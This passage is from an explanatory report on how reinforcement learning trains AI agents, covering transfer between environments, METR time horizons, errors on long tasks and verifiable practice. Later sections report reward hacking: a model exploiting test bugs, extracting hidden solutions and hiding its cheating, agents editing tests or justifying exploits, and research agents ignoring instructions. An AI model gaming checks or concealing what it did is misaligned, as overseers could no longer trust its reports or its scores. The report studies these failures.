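| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the larger model gained 41.5 points in the environment it practised in and 3.4 points in the others, while the 3-billion-parameter model gained 50.7 and 3.3. Skills carried over far better to harder tasks in the same environment. After the larger model practised only the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

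Practice in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because both environments require choosing good search terms. In the WebShop transcripts, the model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar before training. After learning to search for facts, it picked out the important words and found the right product.

Practice in BabyAI, by contrast, cut the WebShop score by nearly two thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list, a habit that hurt it in WebShop.

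In the Meta study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). They first fine-tuned the model on examples from all but Sokoban, because otherwise it almost never succeeded in SciWorld. Then they applied reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. Whichever environment the model practised in, its scores fell in the other three.

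The first two columns of numbers below are the study's measures of how demanding each environment is. The first is the average amount of text the agent has to read at each step, and the second is the average number of steps it takes, with each failure counted as 50 steps. The last column is the average change in the other three environments.

| Practised in | Characters per state | Steps | Gain there (points) | Average change elsewhere |
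|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |

The researchers conclude that training in environments with more to read and longer plans does less harm to performance in other environments, and that realism matters little. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet practice in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, while practice in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it only to 13.0. These results are a reason to be cautious about the importance Surge's researchers attach to realism.

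The Meta researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and ALFWorld's plans were only 1.5 steps shorter than SciWorld's. Larger gains in the training environment also tended to come with larger losses elsewhere. To check whether the size of the gain fully explained the losses, the researchers doubled the training in Sokoban. The gain there rose to 68.4 points, above ALFWorld's, while the average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7 points, still below ALFWorld's 6.7.

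They also tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to half the attempts. This is better evidence because the task stayed the same. The model scored 21.9% in ALFWorld before training, 17.0% after WebShop practice without the extra text, and 25.8% after practice with it. But the extra text mostly just reduced the harm from training, and this was the only one of nine comparisons in which the model ended above its starting score.

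Letting the model reason before each action mattered more. A model that practised in ALFWorld without written reasoning scored 1.0% in WebShop, while one that practised with it scored 30.5%. The first model also had to act without reasoning during the test, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training.

The two studies found opposite effects, even though both include WebShop and ALFWorld. Practice in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 in Xi and colleagues' study and lowered it from 38.3 to 30.5 in Meta's. The models came from different families. Meta's model had also already practised in WebShop, so it had more skill there to lose, while part of the improvement in Xi's models may have come from simply learning to act over many turns.

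The best evidence from a much larger model comes from its developer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on only synthetic agent tasks, with made-up tools, substantially improved the model's results on three outside benchmarks of tool use. Reinforcement learning on only programming and search did not improve them. A developer who wanted a good office assistant would therefore build office tasks to train it on.

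*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found broader transfer for a different skill, predicting how an environment will respond to an agent's action. After reinforcement learning on command-line sessions alone, the model's scores rose by 14.2 points on command-line sessions, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on other tool calls. The gains in the untrained domains appeared within the first 10 training steps. The starting model had never trained as a simulator, so it may have been learning what the task required more than how the environments worked. Predicting what a tool will return also transfers between domains much more easily than knowing which tool to use.

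### A GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning?

These experiments mostly used one environment at a time, whereas the companies are betting on training across thousands. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that reinforcement learning currently generalises poorly, but they blame the narrow range of training. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds environments, and they predict that practice across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They compare this to the change GPT-3 brought. Before GPT-3, developers pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it for each task. GPT-3, a much larger model trained on general text, could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, often better than the fine-tuned models.

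Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice this would take by counting how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1 practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger, comparable to the largest pretraining budgets, would need about 6,000 years of tasks if it reused each task as often as R1 did. They settle on roughly 10,000 years, which they say is about how much human work went into the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

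Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so they propose replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing piece of software and has to build a program that behaves exactly the same way. Its program is then checked against the original. Software is plentiful, as text was for GPT-3, so it could supply many such tasks. They would start with small command-line tools, such as obscure encryption programs, and work up to websites, professional software and games. To succeed, a model would have to read instructions carefully, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep going through something like months of human work.

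Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of work, because a superb programmer may still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

That last concession weakens the comparison with GPT-3. GPT-3 learned from text about law, cooking, gossip and everything else people write about. Replication training could supply a huge number of tasks, but all of them would be programming. In the terms used by the survey of environments, most of the added variety would be new scenarios rather than new domains. Programs embody knowledge of many subjects, and a model that rebuilds accounting software must learn some accounting, but it won't learn from this how to deal with a client whose records are missing.

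Some evidence suggests that training in a variety of environments helps. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in WebShop and then in a second environment, its TextCraft score rose by 10 to 16 points, compared with 7 after WebShop alone. But adding a second environment could also lower the score. Training in TextCraft alone raised the WebShop score to 38.3, and adding BabyAI lowered it to 23.0.

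*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three small Qwen models with 50, 75 and 85 tool-use environments. Their scores on outside tool-use tasks rose with each addition. The second gain was smaller, which *EnvFactory* interprets as diminishing returns, but it also came from adding only 10 environments, not 25. This is near transfer, since both training and testing consisted of calling tools.

*SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the next advances in training agents will come from more environments rather than better algorithms. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents need more environments because those trained in a few fixed ones often fail when the rules change. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even researchers who vary the tasks and environments often keep the same scaffold, so a model could learn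 the scaffold's quirks along with the skill.

Public experiments remain far below the scale that Barnett and colleagues have in mind. *Agent World Model* (2026) used 526 environments and 3,315 tasks, and reports that a limited computing budget prevented the use of more. A failure to find strong far transfer at this scale doesn't refute the prediction, since GPT-3's abilities were also hard to see in much smaller models, but it leaves the prediction resting mainly on the analogy with GPT-3.

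### Why better environments may only sustain the trend

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt disputes some people's prediction that capability would jump suddenly because companies had been training on poor environments and would soon get good ones. He expects better environments to contribute substantially to progress, but he thinks they already did in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend people were extrapolating already included their effect.

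In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which seems huge to the people working on it. Progress would slow without a supply of promising new ideas, so another promising idea is no reason to expect it to speed up.

He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend in AI. They are large-scale deep learning and, less certainly, generative pretraining, the method behind GPT-3. A "GPT-3 moment" would therefore be rare, since his rough rate of one break per decade gives about a 10% chance of one in any given year. He thinks the growth of reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025, but he doesn't count it as a massive break.

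One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt replies that the extra effort would have to come from other projects that were probably not much less useful, and that companies shift their priorities like this all the time. He accepts that environments could be a far better use of effort than everything else, but sees little public evidence for it.

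Lack of money probably won't stop the companies from testing their bet. Greenblatt calculates that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Barber and Denain cite a report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments in a year. Their interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The interviewees said the harder problem was keeping the quality high while making so many.

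Greenblatt's argument is about the speed of progress and doesn't settle how far skills transfer. Companies could stay on trend because they train models on one domain after another, or because training on each new domain helps with all the others. Barnett and colleagues could be right that variety produces adaptable models but wrong about how abruptly it happens. The disagreement matters most for domains where nobody can build good training environments, since only transfer would bring progress there.

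### Telling transfer from coverage in a frontier model

The clearest test would be to leave one domain out. For example, a company could remove every accounting task from reinforcement learning and every accounting demonstration from fine-tuning and mid-training. It would train one model without this material and another with it, using the same starting point and the same amount of computation, then give both a new set of accounting jobs.

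Suppose the model passes 20% of these jobs before training, 60% after the full training, and 55% after the same training without accounting. Training on other tasks then accounts for 35 of the 40 percentage points gained, which is good evidence of transfer. If the model trained without accounting passes only 25%, most of the gain came from training on accounting itself. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, which trained on one environment at a time, the corresponding share from transfer averaged roughly a twelfth.

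The company would need to repeat this for several domains. Accounting shares spreadsheets and arithmetic with many other office jobs, so a result for accounting alone might show only near transfer. To test the prediction of Barnett and colleagues, the company would also vary the number of other domains, say from 10 to 1,000, while keeping the total amount of training the same. If variety teaches a model to adapt, the share gained without direct practice should grow with the number of domains.

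Outsiders can seldom run anything like this, because they would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the full list of training tasks and enough computing power to repeat the training. Barber and Denain describe a market for training environments that is largely hidden from the public. Companies build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret, and pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights to others.

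A new benchmark is an imperfect substitute. A model can't have practised tasks invented after its release, but it may have practised hundreds that resemble them. Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers can also train on imitations of it. Prime Intellect, for example, offers bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks, according to Barber and Denain. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, keeps some of its games private to reduce this problem.

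Public evidence gives some support to the coverage explanation. Chetan Rane, who runs products for agents and training environments at the data company Scale AI, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that "some amount of generalization happens" but has "fundamental limitations". He also said that models from different companies were diverging as some concentrated on programming and others on business or consumer tasks. If skills transferred freely, the choice of training tasks would matter less. Scale AI profits from limited transfer too, since customers whose models generalize poorly have to buy more environments.

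The companies could settle much of this by publishing results from models trained with whole domains left out. DeepSeek's comparison was a limited version of this test, with only two training domains, so nobody outside the companies, and possibly nobody inside them, knows the effect of training on a thousand domains.

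## Can practice produce coherent agency?

AI companies hope their models will keep making progress on a job for weeks, which requires coherent agency as well as separate skills. An agent may do every step well when asked and still fail to do the whole job. Practice has made small models better at working over several turns, and the largest models now finish some software tasks that take experts many hours. It's less clear how much of this progress came from practice, and agents still do badly when they have to judge the quality of their own work.

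### The parts of coherent agency

Suppose an agent has a week to find out why an online shop is losing orders. It needs at least five abilities, and researchers can test each one.

| Ability | In the example | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a goal | On Friday the agent is still looking for lost orders, not tidying the database | Compare the finished work with the original instructions |
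| Planning | It leaves time to test its explanation | Supply a good plan and see whether the results improve |
| Choosing the right skill unprompted | It checks the payment logs without a hint | Compare its success with and without the hint |
| Noticing and repairing errors | It finds that Tuesday's count included test orders and redoes it | Plant a mistake in its earlier work |
| Staying within the task | It doesn't alter customer records or invent a result | Set rules and search the logs for violations |

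Failure alone doesn't show which ability an agent lacks. If the agent succeeds once someone mentions the payment logs, it needs practice at choosing what to do, but if it still fails, it needs practice at reading logs.

### Two pictures of what models lack

Nesov has compared language models to two kinds of people. The first is a stroke patient who still has many abilities but can't call on them automatically. Such a model needs something like rehabilitation, with practice in the basic skills of agency and in using them at the right moments. The second is a person with superhuman knowledge but low general intelligence. Working out how to teach such a model to use the skills of agency might be too difficult. Nesov thought that even if the teaching worked, it wouldn't immediately let anyone turn computing power into research.

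If the first picture is right, a fairly small amount of practice should bring large gains that extend to other tasks, because agents lack the same few skills in all of them. A hint should also often be enough for a failing agent to succeed. If the second is right, the gains should be limited to tasks similar to those practised. The agent might carry out each step perfectly and still choose bad approaches, or stick with them for too long.

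### The arithmetic of long tasks

The chance of finishing a job falls with each additional step it requires, just as the chance of a correct answer falls with each additional token. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task an agent can complete with a given success rate, *s*:

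length = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look as if it is slowing when it isn't.

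The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Error recovery violates the second assumption. If an agent is 99% reliable at each step but immediately notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In this example, learning to repair mistakes helps as much as learning to make ten times fewer of them. In practice, repairs take time, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

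### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long plan made by someone else. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed.

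Five of the seven models in the main test, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on, so the assumption of constant reliability was wrong too. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from learning to predict likely text, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were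 nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate.

Self-conditioning doesn't affect the table above, where the first mistake counts as failure. It matters in real work, where an agent could recover from its first mistake but becomes more likely to make a second. The effect also appeared in more realistic tests, including WebShop and ALFWorld.

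Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text in front of them. But the software also deletes their earlier reasoning at each turn, which may help them start afresh. Deleting the earlier record reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason, so removing earlier text may explain at least part of the improvement. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly.

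In another test, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. GPT-5 did best of the 2025 models tested, with 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. Some of this improvement comes from writing the steps down, which also helped models without special training in reasoning.

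Sinha and colleagues say that success at their task, adding up a list, is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. The task doesn't require a model to decide what to do next.

### Training over many turns

In most of the RLVR experiments on mathematics, the model writes one answer and receives a score. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the model takes an action, reads the result, thinks and acts again until it finishes or reaches a turn limit. The environment then scores the whole attempt, and an algorithm such as GRPO updates the model as usual.

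Practice can teach an agent to recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent clicks the wrong link in several attempts, and in one of them it goes back and completes the task. Only that attempt earns a reward, so training makes going back more likely. An expert's demonstration would rarely contain the wrong click, so it would rarely show how to recover from one. But the agent can learn this only if the limit on turns leaves it enough time to go back and finish the task.

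In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models in five environments without first fine-tuning them on demonstrations. In one, the model had to answer questions with a search engine. With a limit of 10 turns from the start, it improved quickly, but then its performance collapsed and it began to repeat itself and take useless actions. With a limit of 5 turns, training was stable but improvement levelled off. The researchers think long attempts fail early in training partly because one final score gives little indication of which actions earned it.

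*AgentGym-RL* therefore lengthened the attempts gradually, using a method called ScalingInter-RL. For the search task, the limit started at 5 turns and rose to 8 and then 10, changing every 100 training steps. The exact schedule made little difference. In the paper's conference version, seven schedules produced scores between 36.8% and 39.1%, and the best one went up to 15 turns.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores in three of the environments. WebArena consists of working copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum.

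| Environment | Before training (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | Gradual lengthening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Search questions | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the gradual lengthening added 2 to 4 points. The scores by category imply that WebArena had only 50 test tasks, so the gain from lengthening there amounts to two tasks. Xi and colleagues highlight a score of 33% on TextCraft's hardest level, where ordinary reinforcement learning scored zero, but that level seems to have had three tasks, so the difference is one task.

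The most striking result was on SciWorld, the simulated science laboratory, where the score rose from 1.5% to 50.5%. The trained model solved more tasks with two attempts at each than any untrained model did with 64, including one with 235 billion parameters. In the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, by contrast, base models often caught up with trained ones at around 64 attempts. Practice may have more room to create new capabilities on long tasks, because even a model that can do every step will rarely do them all in the right order by chance.

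The transcripts show some of the separate abilities improving. In WebArena, the untrained agent kept clicking on things that did nothing, while the trained agent recovered from mistakes and finished the task. In BabyAI, the trained agent learned to retrace its steps. But in SciWorld, it sometimes chose the wrong skill, recalling a fact when it should have run an experiment. In WebArena, it reached the right page and then clicked and scrolled needlessly. A reward based only on the final result doesn't discourage wasted steps, because the agent gets the same reward with or without them. These are a few selected transcripts, so they don't show how often each behaviour occurred.

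These results suggest the model is more like the stroke patient than the erudite person of low ability, because a short course of practice turned near-total failure into frequent success. But the model was scored only in environments it had practised in, and in the earlier transfer experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to other environments. The tasks also lasted only ten or fifteen turns, far less than a week's work.

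### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time humans take. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

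A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

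METR's results also cast doubt on the idea that models fail long tasks because of random slips. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random, with an even chance of success on each run, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. This suggests that GPT-5 lacked something needed for the tasks it always failed, and targeted practice might supply it.

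METR originally found that time horizons doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and warns that METR's choice of tasks may have exaggerated the change.

The estimates have since become much less stable. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. The more serious problem is that the tasks are now too short to measure the best agents reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. There is too little data on longer tasks to locate the point where the curve crosses 50%.

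Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how they treated attempts where the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours (margin of error 5 to 40 hours) when those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

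According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. It had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. Such cheating may take persistence and planning, so an agent can get better at some parts of coherent agency while getting worse at staying within the task. Reinforcement learning may cause both changes at once, since it rewards whatever passes the checker.

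METR also cautions that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of using automatic scoring.

### Six days of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no program could score. They had an agent try to answer the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about how to detect when tables of data have changed in ways that mislead a model. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

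The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded after a few failed tests that no method of that kind could work.

The agents were excellent at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one found the cause and fixed it. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold, which the researchers had to patch. In a survey before the test, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

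The agents failed at other parts of coherent agency. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both also ignored explicit instructions, including the conference's nine-page limit.

Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that acted as a referee. In 15 rounds of revision, the referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could notice a fundamental error in their research but couldn't fix it, even though they repaired broken machines without difficulty.

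Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use it. This is close to what Nesov expected of the erudite person of low ability, who could learn the skills of agency but still be unable to turn computing power into research.

But the agents may never have practised this kind of work. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, developers could use the referee's judgments as a training reward if they are reliable. Nobody knows yet whether they are, because both papers it judged were bad, and a referee that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Until somebody tries such training, the experiment can't show whether the model is unable to learn research judgment or hasn't been taught it.

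The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions when it used OpenAI's own scaffold, so the first scaffold probably didn't cause them. The researchers found no significant cheating in the main runs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

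### How much of this comes from practice?

*AgentGym-RL* gives the clearest answer because it compares the same model before and after training. It shows that practice can improve planning and recovery in small models, over at most a few dozen turns and in the environments where they practised.

METR's trend covers far longer tasks but compares different products. A newer model may have more parameters, better pretraining data, more reinforcement learning and a better scaffold than its predecessor. By the formula above, any change that halves the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, whether or not it has practised long tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that size alone helped models sustain longer tasks. The rising horizons are therefore consistent with practice producing coherent agency, but they would look much the same if larger models and better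 data had caused most of the improvement.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested finished products, so their results can't show how much worse the agents would have been without practice. A company could find out by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on tasks of every length and the other only on tasks that take people less than an hour. If the second copy did nearly as well on eight-hour tasks, practice on long tasks would add little once an agent could do each step reliably. If it did much worse, agents would need to practise staying on course, and developers would need many long tasks, which are expensive to build and slow to run.

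### Do longer tasks make errors less coherent?

An agent that fails may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be doing something different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study led by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured which kind of failure is more common. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

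error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

The programming results record which of a project's tests the agent's code passed. If the code passes a test in 3 of 10 runs, the error is 0.7, made up of a squared bias of 0.49 and a variance of 0.21, so the incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.7, or 30%. If the agent improves and passes in 9 of 10 runs, the error falls to 0.1, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so the incoherence rises to 90%. High incoherence therefore means that the agent's remaining failures are inconsistent, even if the agent is reliable overall.

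The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions usually get longer attempts, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

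Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that larger networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

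They didn't compare models with and without practice at long tasks, and they don't claim to know what causes the incoherence. Their result can be consistent with METR's observation that GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, because an agent can fail the same task in a different way each time.

Inconsistent failures should be easier to train away than consistent ones, because GRPO needs some successes to compare with the failures. Multi-turn practice might therefore substantially reduce incoherence on tasks the agent sometimes completes.

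Averaging several answers also helps. When Hägele and colleagues combined the answers of one OpenAI model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But an agent usually can't take an action 30 times and average the results. It has to notice its mistakes as it goes. Allowing the models more reasoning may help them do this, but it reduced incoherence only slightly.

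## Which skills can be practised, and can the loop run without people?

A model can practise a skill at scale if a verifier can score its attempts and it can make thousands of them with little compute. Programming meets both conditions, and researchers have automated much of the work of making programming exercises. In 2026, agents began to run large parts of the practice loop, choosing data and training small models to do better on a given test. People still chose the tests, and the agents sometimes cheated on them.

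### Verifiability and grindability

A skill is verifiable if a person or program can reliably tell whether an attempt succeeded. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a skill must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be reset to its starting state. Models need many attempts because they learn so little from each one.

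Coding is both verifiable and grindable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a codebase and ask each to add the same missing feature.

Patel contrasts coding with computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. It's easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of common applications such as Slack and Gmail, but only with a lot of labour. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why progress in computer use has been slow. He also mentions that models see far less high-quality visual material in pretraining, and that video fills up their context quickly. He expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of applications themselves. Building them would also give the models coding practice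 much like replication training.

| Skill | Can a verifier score it? | Can a model repeat it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, by running tests | Yes |
| Buying something on a live website | Yes | Only in a copy of the site |
| Writing a good short story | Readers disagree | Yes |
| Winning a court case | Yes, but perhaps years later | No |

Patel gives four examples of skills that nobody can practise inside a data centre: arguing court cases, building a business, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. A court gives its verdict once, long after the lawyer made the important decisions, and nobody can rerun the trial with a different opening argument. The verdict also doesn't reliably measure the lawyer's skill, because a good lawyer can lose a weak case.

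Suppose a new way of arguing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a lawyer would need to argue about 1,600 cases each way to detect the difference reliably. A coding agent can make that many attempts in parallel, but few law firms will ever have that many comparable cases.

Developers could simulate trials with another model as the judge. The trained model would then learn to persuade that judge, and nobody would know whether its arguments worked on real judges until real verdicts came in. Other parts of legal work, such as finding precedents and checking citations, are much easier to practise. A model could therefore become an excellent legal researcher while getting very little practice at deciding whether a client should settle.

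### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task the developer intended. A coding agent might edit the tests, or write a program that prints the expected answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so if the verifier has a flaw, the model may practise exploiting it while its score keeps rising.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests how often agents engage in reward hacking in tasks that involve tools. In 72% of the cases found, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning, which suggests that models often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Simple changes to the environments cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed as many tasks.

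Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This is a problem for practice loops, because the most useful exercises are those the model often fails.

### Turning existing problems into environments

*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn ordinary programming problems into practice at using tools. One problem is to find the number closest to *K* in a sorted list. In the CodeGym version, the agent can't see the list and has to search it one tool call at a time. One tool gives the agent *K* and the length of the list, another returns the number at any position the agent chooses, and a third submits its answer.

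A language model writes each environment and makes mistakes, so a language model also writes ten programs that try to solve the task using only the tools, to check that it is possible. The environment stays if at least one program passes all the tests. Du and colleagues then removed tasks that took fewer than 10 tool calls or more than 256, and tasks that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more than once in four attempts. This left over 80,000 tasks in about 13,000 environments.

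Even with a correct verifier, a model may not practise the intended skill. Once some reasoning models had enough information, they worked out the answer by reasoning alone instead of using the remaining tools. Du and colleagues therefore made those models' tasks harder to solve this way.

One study compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same Qwen model. The outside tests included customer service, household chores and logic puzzles.

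| Training | New CodeGym environments (%) | Average of outside tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Records of the solution programs at work | 65.6 | 41.3 |
| Records of a stronger model at work | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 49.6 |

Reinforcement learning gained 7.3 points on the outside tests, and copying a stronger model gained 5.6. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the tasks themselves, although Du and colleagues conclude that models need to learn actively for their skills to generalise. The quality of the tasks also mattered, as reinforcement learning gained only 3.9 points without the filters for length and difficulty.

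People supplied the template for the environments and the thresholds for the filters. CodeGym also needs solved problems to start from, so it can't make exercises in a subject where nobody has collected them.

### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without an existing set of problems. The model writes short Python programs and then solves three kinds of puzzles about them: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program to match some examples. Python runs the code and checks the answers.

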